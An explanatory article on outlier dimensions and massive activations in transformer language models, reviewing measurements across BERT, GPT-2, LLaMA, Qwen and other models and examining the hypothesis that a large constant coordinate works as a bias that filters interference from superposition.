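# Outlier dimensions in transformers and the noise-suppression hypothesis

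## Background: the residual stream, normalization and interference between features

Outlier dimensions are coordinates of a transformer's internal vectors that hold values many times larger than the other coordinates do. They appear in most trained transformers. A transformer represents more properties of the text than it has coordinates, so the representations overlap and each property adds a little false signal to the others. The noise-suppression hypothesis proposes that outlier dimensions develop because they reduce the effect of this false signal. Rival explanations attribute these dimensions to the attention mechanism, the prediction of frequent words, or the training algorithm.

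### The residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. The vector has $d$ entries, called dimensions or coordinates, and $d$ is fixed for a given model (1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B).

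Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by a matrix to get a shorter "value" vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. The head then averages the values of the current token and the tokens before it, using weights that sum to 1. Each weight depends on how well a "query" computed from the current token matches a "key" computed from the token being weighted. A second matrix maps the average back to $d$ entries, and the head adds the result to the current token's stream.

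A feed-forward layer, or MLP, computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ for each token separately, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. The entries of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ are the layer's neurons. "Reading" from the residual stream means multiplying it by a matrix such as $W_{\text{in}}$, and "writing" means adding the output of a matrix such as $W_{\text{out}}$ to it.

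Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer writes its negative, and the stream has limited space. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and all of their output has to pass through the stream.

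### Normalization

Every layer adds something to the vectors, so they tend to grow with depth, and unevenly. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) measured the length of the vectors at every layer of seven models, using a million tokens of Wikipedia. The average length was about 12 in Llama-3-8B and 812 in GPT-Neo 1.3B. In Llama-2-7B the average was 44, and the longest vector measured 3,288.

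Most current models therefore place a normalization step before each layer, a design called pre-norm. With $h$ for the stream as it enters a block of one attention layer and one MLP, the block computes

$$a = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}_1(h)), \qquad m = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}_2(h + a)), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + a + m.$$

The model normalizes only the copy of the residual stream that goes into each layer. The stream itself keeps its original size, so a very large coordinate can persist through dozens of layers while each layer receives a rescaled version of it.

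The simpler of the two common normalizations is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}.$$

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and usually adds a learned shift $\beta$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i,$$

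where $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the $d$ entries of that one vector, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (implementations of RMSNorm include one too). The multiplier $\gamma_i$ is the gain. It starts at 1 and training adjusts it separately for each dimension. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all use RMSNorm.

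RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same number, the RMS of the input, so a change in any one coordinate alters the normalized value of every other. The overall scale of the input has no effect, because doubling $x$ also doubles the RMS. Before the gain is applied, every normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues describe the gain's further effect on length as marginal, but in their own figures for Llama-3-8B, the vectors that enter the attention layers have an average length of about 29, so the gain there removes more than half of the length.

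For outlier dimensions, the difference between the two normalizations is mostly small. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, so when the mean is already zero the two operations agree, apart from the shift. Gupta and colleagues found that before any normalization, the vectors in six of their seven models were on average within about 1.5 degrees of perpendicular to that direction. The exception was GPT-2 XL at 101 degrees, and even at that angle the subtraction shortens a vector by only about 2 percent.

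### Features and dimensions

Much research on the internals of language models assumes that the models represent properties of the input as directions. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a property a feature. If feature $i$ has the unit vector $w_i$ as its direction and is present with strength $a_i$, the residual stream holds the sum $x = \sum_i a_i w_i$, and a layer can recover the feature's strength by taking the dot product $w_i \cdot x$. Such a direction usually has nonzero entries in very many coordinates. The assumption of linear representation has a good deal of support, but it has not been established for everything a transformer computes.

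The literature on outliers uses the word "feature" differently. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on running large models with 8-bit numbers, defines a feature as "a particular dimension" of the hidden state. Its "outlier features" are single coordinates with very large values, and the term does not imply that they represent anything in the text. It is safer to use "feature" for a direction that represents a property of the input and "dimension" for one entry of the vector. In these terms, *LLM.int8()* reports outlier dimensions, and whether any feature lies along them is a separate empirical question.

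### Superposition and interference

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. Superposition means using such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions, which causes some overlap between features.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks. They trained a model to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the model stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sparsity matters because overlapping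 features interfere with each other only when they are active.

That harm is interference. Expanding the readout of feature 0 gives

$$w_0 \cdot x = a_0 + \sum_{j \neq 0} a_j\,(w_0 \cdot w_j),$$

and everything after $a_0$ is false signal from other features.

If the feature directions are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the overlap $w_0 \cdot w_j$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. This is because the overlap is the coordinate of $w_j$ on an axis along $w_0$, and the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the typical size is $1/64$, or about 0.016.

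Now let 100 other features be active, each with strength 1. Their contributions partly cancel, because the signs are random, and it is the variances that add. The total has a variance of $100/4096$ and a typical size of

$$\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16.$$

The reading for a feature is about 1 if the feature is present and about 0 if it is absent, give or take 0.16 in both cases. Noise of this size rarely causes an error for any single feature, but a model may represent a great many. If it represents 50,000, of which 100 are present, and a layer treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that a feature is present, about 34 absent features will exceed that threshold by chance. With 1,000 features present instead of 100, the noise would be about 0.49, half the size of the signal.

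The noise depends on the strengths of the features as well as their number. In general it is about $\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 / d}$, so one feature with strength 10 causes as much interference as 100 features with strength 1. Since nearly perpendicular vectors approximately follow the Pythagorean rule, $\sum_j a_j^2$ is close to the squared length of $x$, and the noise estimate is nearly equal to RMS($x$), the number RMSNorm divides by. In the example above, with all gains at 1, normalization brings the noise to about 1 and a feature of strength 1 to about 6.4.

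All this assumes random directions and independent activity. Training could improve on random directions, though less than one might expect. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical lower bound: among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. The same expression also bounds the root-mean-square overlap. For 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, even a perfect arrangement would beat random directions by only about 4 percent on that average.

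Training can affect which features overlap and by how much. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, frequent features ended up close to the ideal arrangement with small, even overlaps, while rare features had larger ones. A network could also keep features that tend to occur together at right angles and let features that never occur together overlap. A layer can also read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own, and a nonlinearity with a negative bias can remove small false signals entirely.

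Interference can also be larger than the estimate, because features in real text are correlated and correlated activity can prevent their contributions from cancelling. If the 100 active features in the example all had overlaps of $+1/64$ with the feature in question, the false signal would be 1.56, larger than the true one.

Evidence from real models suggests that the $1/\sqrt{d}$ figure is at least the right order of magnitude. Liu and colleagues examined the matrix that produces the next-token scores in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found average squared overlaps between its rows of roughly $1/d$. However, they treated each vocabulary token as one feature and examined only this output matrix, so the features that middle layers use could have quite different geometry.

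### Why single coordinates should not stand out

Nothing in the account so far gives any individual coordinate a special role, and for the residual stream this is close to a theorem. Suppose we replace every vector $x$ in the stream by $Qx$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). We also replace each matrix that reads from the stream, $W_{\text{in}}$, by $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$, and each matrix that writes to it, $W_{\text{out}}$, by $QW_{\text{out}}$. Every layer then receives $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, as before, and adds its old output in rotated form. RMSNorm still divides by the same number, because $Q$ leaves the length of a vector unchanged. Its gain does treat coordinates individually, but it can first be multiplied into the next reading matrix. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this step. The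 embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation, as *ARO* (2026) spells out.

The result is a model with the same outputs and different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its architecture gives features no reason to line up with the coordinate axes. The neurons inside an MLP layer do have a privileged basis, because the function $\sigma$ acts on them one at a time and a general rotation there would change the result. The proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) allows only reorderings of these neurons. LayerNorm is a partial exception within the stream, since subtracting the mean singles out the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. That direction favors no single coordinate, however, and according to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), one can rewrite a LayerNorm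 model as an equivalent RMSNorm model by folding the subtraction into neighboring matrices.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry on a trained model that used RMSNorm with one shared gain. They randomly rotated all its matrices, and the loss changed less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

If feature directions are unrelated to the coordinate axes, a strong feature should put only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its strength on each coordinate, and the coordinates of a token's vector should look like draws from a bell curve. The largest of 4,096 such draws is typically a little under four times the RMS. Dettmers and colleagues report coordinates up to 20 times larger than the others, which a bell curve would essentially never produce. Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy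 a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. They found values far above 3 for their model's coordinates, but almost exactly 3 after randomly rotating the same vectors.

We therefore need to explain both why the stream contains such a large component and why that component lies along a coordinate axis. Explaining what the component does for the model may answer only the first question. For example, any benefit from making the vector longer would be just as large if the extra length were spread over all 4,096 coordinates. The symmetry applies to what a finished model computes, but not necessarily to the training process.

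## What has been measured: which dimensions are large, on which tokens, in which models

Transformers contain two kinds of very large coordinates. The residual stream at one layer can be written as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. An outlier dimension is a column with large values in most of its rows. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, call such a column a residual sink. A massive activation is a single extreme entry. Massive activations also occur in a few fixed columns, but only in the rows of a few tokens, usually the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a period. Many papers don't distinguish the two, partly because massive activations had no separate name until 2024.

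The difference matters for the noise-suppression hypothesis because a coordinate that is large on nearly every token could change how each layer processes all those tokens. A massive activation on the first token changes only that token's vector and can affect other tokens only through attention.

### BERT and GPT-2

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT and related models, which learn to fill in masked words. These models use a post-norm design, which applies LayerNorm after adding each layer's output to the residual stream. LayerNorm's learned gain and shift therefore act directly on the vector that the next layer receives, and a large gain or shift in one dimension produces a large coordinate there. Kovaleva and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if both its gain and its shift were at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean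 in at least half of the layers.

Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, 308 and 381, met this criterion. In a brief check on Wikipedia text, up to 95 percent of tokens had abnormally large values in these dimensions, so they are outlier dimensions as this report uses the term.

The team measured the importance of both dimensions by setting their gain and shift to zero in all 12 layers. This changed 48 parameters, less than 0.0001 percent of the model's total. The loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas zeroing two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Even in BERT-small, which has four layers, it rose from 2.26 to 2.93.

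Parameter size explains only part of the damage, because removing the same dimension in every layer did more harm than removing larger parameters at scattered positions. When the team zeroed the 24 largest gains in BERT-base, wherever they were, along with the matching shifts, the loss reached only 2.74. When the team chose the 24 largest shifts instead, it reached 3.42.

The effect on other tasks depended on when the two dimensions were removed. Removing them after fine-tuning BERT-base for a task lowered the score on a sentence-similarity test by 44 points. Removing them before fine-tuning lowered the score on each task by at most 2.9 points. The fine-tuned model therefore depends on these dimensions, but BERT-base can learn the tasks nearly as well without them.

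Other groups found similar values in the same year. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao reported them in BERT and RoBERTa, according to Kovaleva and colleagues. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Timkey and van Schijndel found coordinates of up to 3,000 in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2. These few dimensions dominated several standard measures of similarity between representations, so a comparison of hidden states may reflect only a handful of coordinates out of hundreds.

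GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so Kovaleva and colleagues had to remove dimensions from the output matrices of its MLP layers instead. In GPT-2 large, removing the most damaging dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Removing six at once multiplied the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300.

### Larger language models

Dettmers and colleagues studied outlier dimensions because the values in a vector share one scale in 8-bit format, so one very large value makes many small ones round to zero. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and on at least 6 percent of tokens. They applied this criterion to ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters.

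A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. The 13-billion-parameter model had seven such dimensions. Ordinary coordinates mostly stayed between −3.5 and 3.5, while the most common outlier in the 13-billion-parameter model had a median of −58. Nearly all the outlier dimensions in the larger models kept the same sign from token to token.

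The team also set these dimensions to zero. In a typical attention head, the largest attention weight fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 percent. Setting seven random dimensions to zero raised perplexity by about 0.1 percent. The model depends on the outliers, but this comparison does little to explain why. Setting a coordinate to zero is a far bigger change when its usual value is −58 than when it is 0.5. The damage could come from losing information that varies from token to token, or from losing a constant that later layers depend on.

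### Massive activations

Sun and colleagues separated the effect of a constant from that of varying information, but they studied massive activations rather than outlier dimensions. Under their "loose but broad" definition, a massive activation is a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. The table gives their measurements for three models.

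| Model | Largest value | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces a grid of about 40,000 entries, and at most four of them are massive activations. Their size varies little with the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

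When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity became infinite and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69 percent to 37 percent. When they instead replaced the values with their averages over many texts, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy barely changed. The model therefore needs the values to be present but makes almost no use of their small variations. Dettmers and colleagues zeroed outlier dimensions but did not try replacing them with their averages, so their experiment does not show whether the same is true of those dimensions.

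Massive activations usually appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then fade. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in several model families and traced the jump to the MLP of a single layer and the normalization just before it. In Qwen3-4B, the paper's main example, the jump occurs only on the first token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the cause to one fixed coordinate in the input of that MLP. When this coordinate is high enough (in some models, low enough), the MLP writes a massive activation.

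*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activation values in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the maximum of the 16-bit format float16, which is about 65,000. The overflow produced infinities and invalid gradients.

### How the criterion changes the result

These studies measured different quantities, so their counts of outliers are hard to compare.

| Study | Quantity | Threshold | How many tokens |
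|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Gain and shift of LayerNorm | 3 standard deviations, in half of the layers | Not part of the criterion |
| Dettmers and colleagues | Inputs to the attention and MLP matrices | Magnitude 6, in 25% of layers | At least 6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Single entries of the residual stream | Magnitude 100 and about 1,000 times the median | One is enough |
| Qiu and colleagues | Average magnitude of each dimension in the stream | None; they rank the dimensions | Average over all tokens |

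Some researchers also tuned their thresholds to the models. Kovaleva and colleagues lowered theirs to two standard deviations for RoBERTa and to a third of the layers for BERT-large. Dettmers and colleagues chose their layer and token thresholds so that their smallest model would have a single outlier. A count of one or two outliers in a small model therefore partly reflects the choice of thresholds.

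Whether a dimension counts as an outlier depends on where it is measured as well as on the threshold. In a pre-norm model, the vectors that enter the query, key, value and first MLP matrices have already passed through normalization and its gain, so a dimension can be very large in the residual stream and small at these inputs. In one model with 2,048 dimensions, Qiu and colleagues found an outlier dimension whose gain fell as low as 0.004. Dividing by the RMS limits a coordinate's magnitude to $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$, so this gain reduces it to at most about 0.18, far below the threshold of 6. Conversely, a large gain could push an unremarkable coordinate of the stream past 6. The dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues counted may therefore overlap only partly with those that Qiu and colleagues ranked, although Qiu and colleagues treat them as one phenomenon.

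A fixed threshold is also a problem in the residual stream because models differ so much in scale. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, the average vector length of 812 corresponds to an RMS of about 18 per coordinate, so a threshold of 6 could include many ordinary coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, the same threshold is 30 times the median magnitude.

Relative measures avoid this problem. The max-to-median ratio divides the largest magnitude in a vector by the median magnitude. Kurtosis, for a vector with a mean near zero, is

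$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power makes it very sensitive to a few large entries. As an illustration, take 4,096 coordinates from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and replace one of them with a larger value:

| Largest coordinate | Max-to-median ratio | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| About 3.7 (no replacement) | 5.5 | 3 |
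| 20 | 30 | 35 |
| 60 | 89 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 1,480 | 4,060 |

Kurtosis detects moderate outliers well, but it cannot exceed $d$, which is 4,096 here, so it barely distinguishes a coordinate of 1,000 from one of 10,000, while the ratio keeps growing. A coordinate of 20 or 60 would not meet Sun and colleagues' definition, although it is far larger than a bell curve would predict.

Neither measure distinguishes an outlier dimension from a massive activation when applied to a single token. That requires comparing tokens, but one token can put a dimension near the top of a ranking by average magnitude. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a single value of 2,600 adds 0.63 to the average magnitude of its dimension, which is three times the median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B. In a text of 100 tokens, it adds 26. Qiu and colleagues also plotted the values token by token, which guards against this. Using the median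 over tokens would be a simpler safeguard.

Sun and colleagues tested directly whether outlier dimensions overlap with the dimensions that hold massive activations. They applied the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and also required a dimension to meet it in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which holds massive activations. The criterion's 6 percent of tokens is about 246 in a text of 4,096, so the few tokens with massive activations could not have met it alone. At least by this threshold, dimensions such as 1415 and 2533 are therefore unremarkable on most other tokens.

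### Recent models

The separation is less clear in some newer models. Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four open models from 2024 and 2025 and recorded the attention weights and the residual stream at every layer.

| Model | Attention sink on a real token | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Yes, above 1,000 in dimensions 1806 and 1423 | Yes, dimension 1423 |
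| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weaker | None prominent; largest value 38.5 | Yes, dimension 1572 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | No | No | Yes |

The two categories do not overlap in the LLaMA2 models, but dimension 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B belongs to both, since it is large on most tokens and extreme on the first token. Qiu and colleagues write that the outliers in BERT largely correspond to massive activations, while Kovaleva and colleagues saw unusual values on up to 95 percent of tokens. These descriptions could both be true if the values in BERT are also large on most tokens and much larger on a few special ones.

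GPT-OSS is the most informative of the four models because it has outlier dimensions but no massive activations and no attention sinks on real tokens. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention although it carries little information. GPT-OSS has a learned substitute built into its attention layers, so no real token has to serve as a sink. The outlier dimensions in this model therefore cannot be just a by-product of attention sinks, and an explanation of massive activations need not also explain outlier dimensions.

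The same team got a similar result in its own training runs. They replaced ordinary attention in a 2-billion-parameter model with linear attention, which does not force a token's attention weights to sum to 1. The largest value in the stream fell from about 6,000 to 510 and the massive activations disappeared, but the outlier dimensions persisted. This comparison is more controlled than the one between GPT-OSS and the other released models, which differ in training data and many design choices.

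Qiu and colleagues compare the four released models mainly through heat maps averaged over layers, with no fixed threshold for an outlier dimension. They do not report the size or position of the outlier dimensions in GPT-OSS. The heat maps show that some columns consistently stand out, but not that GPT-OSS has outliers as strong as those in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

In vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, massive activations and outlier dimensions can each be seen without the other. Sun and colleagues examined three ViT-L models, which are the same size but were trained by different methods. CLIP and DINOv2 had fewer than four massive activations per image, on patches with no fixed position. MAE, which is trained to reconstruct hidden patches, had none, but its dimension 927 was large on every token. This outlier dimension formed without any text,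 so the statistics of words cannot explain it.

### Whether outliers emerge with scale

Dettmers and colleagues reported that outlier dimensions spread suddenly as models grow from 6 to about 6.7 billion parameters, going from roughly 65 percent of layers to all of them and from 35 to 75 percent of tokens. This is the best-known claim about outlier dimensions, but their detailed results are more complicated. The last column below gives the median value of the most common outlier in each model.

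| Model | Parameters | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| Fairseq | 125 million | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| Fairseq | 1.3 billion | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq | 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
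| Fairseq | 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq | 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

GPT-J, on one side of the jump, comes from EleutherAI, while Meta trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model on the other side with its Fairseq software. Some of the difference between them could therefore come from training data, numerical precision or architecture. There is still a large increase among the Fairseq models alone, somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but there are no models between those sizes, so its location can't be narrowed further. The trend at smaller sizes is also uneven, with outliers on more than twice as many tokens in the 1.3-billion-parameter Fairseq model as in the 2.7-billion-parameter one.

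Outlier size also varies widely between model families. The smallest Fairseq model had a median outlier of −23, compared with −9 for a GPT-2 model with 12 times as many parameters.

Dettmers and colleagues noted that the shift looks gradual when the models are ordered by perplexity instead of size, with the number of outlier dimensions never falling as perplexity improves. They concluded that size is only one of several factors. But across the ten models from three families, better perplexity also goes along with more parameters and different training, so the data cannot isolate the cause.

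In a blog post that he describes as more speculative than the paper, Dettmers reports that the number of outliers grew from about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model to about 60 at 13 billion. It reached only about 95 in OPT-66B, so the rapid growth seems to be temporary. The post also introduced the noise-suppression hypothesis to the literature on these dimensions, proposing that the outliers help a model remove irrelevant features.

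Small models already have outlier dimensions. BERT-small has them with only four layers, and Kovaleva and colleagues produced an outlier dimension by training a BERT model with eight layers and 512 dimensions from scratch. Outliers spread to more layers and tokens in larger models, but their presence in small ones shows that an explanation cannot depend on an ability that appears only at billions of parameters.

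Large models do not always have pronounced outliers. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models of the same architecture with different settings, then compressed their weights and activations to 8 bits. They used the resulting loss of accuracy as their main indicator of outliers, since large outliers make this kind of compression inaccurate. At 6 billion parameters, a model trained with strong weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero during training, lost 0.09 percent of its accuracy, and one trained with weak weight decay lost 1.36 percent. Training in float16 also made models more sensitive to compression than training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range.

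The team then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with the most favorable settings. The largest lost only about a quarter of a percent, whereas OPT models of 6.7 billion parameters and above lost far more under a similar procedure. By the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, the new models had no outlier dimensions. This is strong evidence that the shift at 6.7 billion parameters is avoidable, but weaker evidence that the models had no unusual coordinates. A dimension could be much larger than the others and still stay under a magnitude of 6.

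In these experiments, the team saw very little loss from compression at 410 million parameters under any of the settings, so they moved to 6 billion for the comparison. Larger models seem more prone to strong outliers, and training choices then affect whether those outliers develop. Almost all of the 6-billion-parameter variants were about equally accurate before compression, so if outlier dimensions do suppress noise, a model of that size can apparently reach the same accuracy with much smaller outliers.

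## The hypothesis, and a large coordinate as a threshold

Two texts propose that outlier dimensions suppress noise, but they mean different things by noise. One is the August 2022 blog post by Dettmers, who argues that a transformer has two streams of processing: one learns features that explain the input, and the other learns features that remove other features. A classifier that tells cats from dogs, for example, should sharpen features that differ, such as eyes and ears, and remove shared ones, such as fur color. Text activates many weak features at once, and removing the irrelevant ones in early layers leaves fewer conflicts for later layers.

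In this account, layers share outlier dimensions as a tool to remove noise. If one dimension always holds a very large value with a known sign, any layer can switch off an output by putting a suitable weight on that dimension. Dettmers connects this to the jump at around 6.7 billion parameters. He reports that in smaller models, some layers still used a different dimension for their outliers. He left many of the post's observations out of the paper because they were too difficult to verify robustly.

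The other text is a hackathon paper, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023), in which Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues ask whether transformers develop outlier dimensions to dampen noise from superposition and interference. They suggest that a model might activate a "noise suppression feature" in contexts prone to interference, which would be easier than changing how it stores its features. They discuss this in one paragraph of their introduction, and none of their experiments measures an outlier dimension.

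Their experiments test a different idea on a one-layer model that uses the SoLU activation function. SoLU amplifies a layer's strongest neurons and suppresses the weak ones, which makes more neurons interpretable. It also lowers performance unless the model has an extra LayerNorm after the MLP. SoLU's designers suspected that the model "smears" the suppressed features over many neurons and recovers them later. The extra LayerNorm may be what recovers them.

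Bagiński and colleagues first tracked LayerNorm's scaling factor, which is one divided by the standard deviation of its input. The factor rose with text length for ordinary sentences and for repetitions of "ice", but for random words it peaked at about 15 tokens and fell steadily after 25. They then looked for neurons with weak activations before LayerNorm and a large effect on the loss after it, and found no distinct group. Finally, they selected tokens where the MLP mattered a lot although no single neuron stood out. LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations at those tokens any more than at random positions.

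They found no compelling evidence for smearing, and they warn that the paper may contain errors because they wrote it quickly. These results neither support nor undermine the noise-suppression hypothesis. A one-layer model would also be a poor test of Dettmers's account, in which many layers share one dimension.

Irrelevant features and interference need different remedies. An irrelevant feature is present in the input but not needed for the task, such as fur color in a photograph of a cat. Interference is a false reading, such as a sign of fur color in a text that has nothing to do with animals. A filter that removes weak readings reduces interference as long as false readings are weaker than true ones. It reduces irrelevant features only if they are weak too.

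### Dettmers's example

Dettmers illustrates the removal with four tokens that have four coordinates each, one of which is an outlier. A matrix turns each token's vector into four outputs, numbered 0 to 3, and the aim is to remove outputs 0 and 3. Every output gives the three ordinary coordinates a weight of −1. The outlier gets a weight of 1 in the outputs to be removed and −1 in the other two. For the token $[0, 1, -60, 4]$, the results are

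$$-0 - 1 - 60 - 4 = -65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0 - 1 + 60 - 4 = 55.$$

The outputs then go through a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the total, so the results sum to 1. A gap of 120 leaves each removed output with about $10^{-52}$ times the weight of a surviving one. The result is $[0, 0.5, 0.5, 0]$.

| Token | Outputs 0 and 3 | Outputs 1 and 2 | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
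| [0, 1, −60, 4] | −65 | 55 | [0, 0.5, 0.5, 0] |
| [3, 0, −50, −2] | −51 | 49 | [0, 0.5, 0.5, 0] |
| [−1, 0, −55, 1] | −55 | 55 | [0, 0.5, 0.5, 0] |
| [3, 2, −60, 1] | −66 | 54 | [0, 0.5, 0.5, 0] |

The example shows that a single large coordinate can override everything else in the vector. The drawback is that all four tokens get the same result even though their ordinary coordinates differ. Changing the weights on those coordinates would not help much. As long as no weight exceeds 1 in magnitude, the ordinary coordinates can change the gap between two outputs by at most 12, while the outlier makes it at least 100.

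### A constant coordinate is a bias

The same arithmetic applies to a neuron in an MLP layer. Suppose that dimension $k$ holds the same value $c$ on every token. A neuron with weights $w$ then receives

$$w \cdot x = \sum_{i \neq k} w_i x_i + w_k c,$$

where $w_k c$ is a fixed number that does not depend on the token. Such a number is called a bias, and many models have a separate learned parameter for it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use this equivalence to simplify their notation: a bias is the same thing as a weight on a coordinate that never changes.

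Since every neuron has its own weight $w_k$, one constant coordinate can give every neuron in every layer a different bias. If $c$ is large in magnitude, the weights can be small. The median outlier in the 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues studied is −58, so a weight of 0.0086 produces a bias of about −0.5.

The weights would have to be small in practice, because the bias must be about as large as the signals to separate them from noise. With Dettmers's weights of 1 and −1, a neuron with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, would have a bias of about −60 or 60. At −60 the neuron would be off for nearly every input, and at 60 it would almost always be on and would filter nothing.

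### How a threshold filters interference

A negative bias acts as a threshold, because a ReLU neuron with bias −0.5 responds only when the rest of its input exceeds 0.5. The toy models of superposition rely on this when they estimate the strength of feature $j$ as $\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$. Elhage and colleagues show that when only one feature is active, ReLU sets every negative false signal to zero, and a negative bias pushes small positive ones below zero so that ReLU removes them too. When they made the features sparse enough, the trained networks allowed positive false signals and used negative biases.

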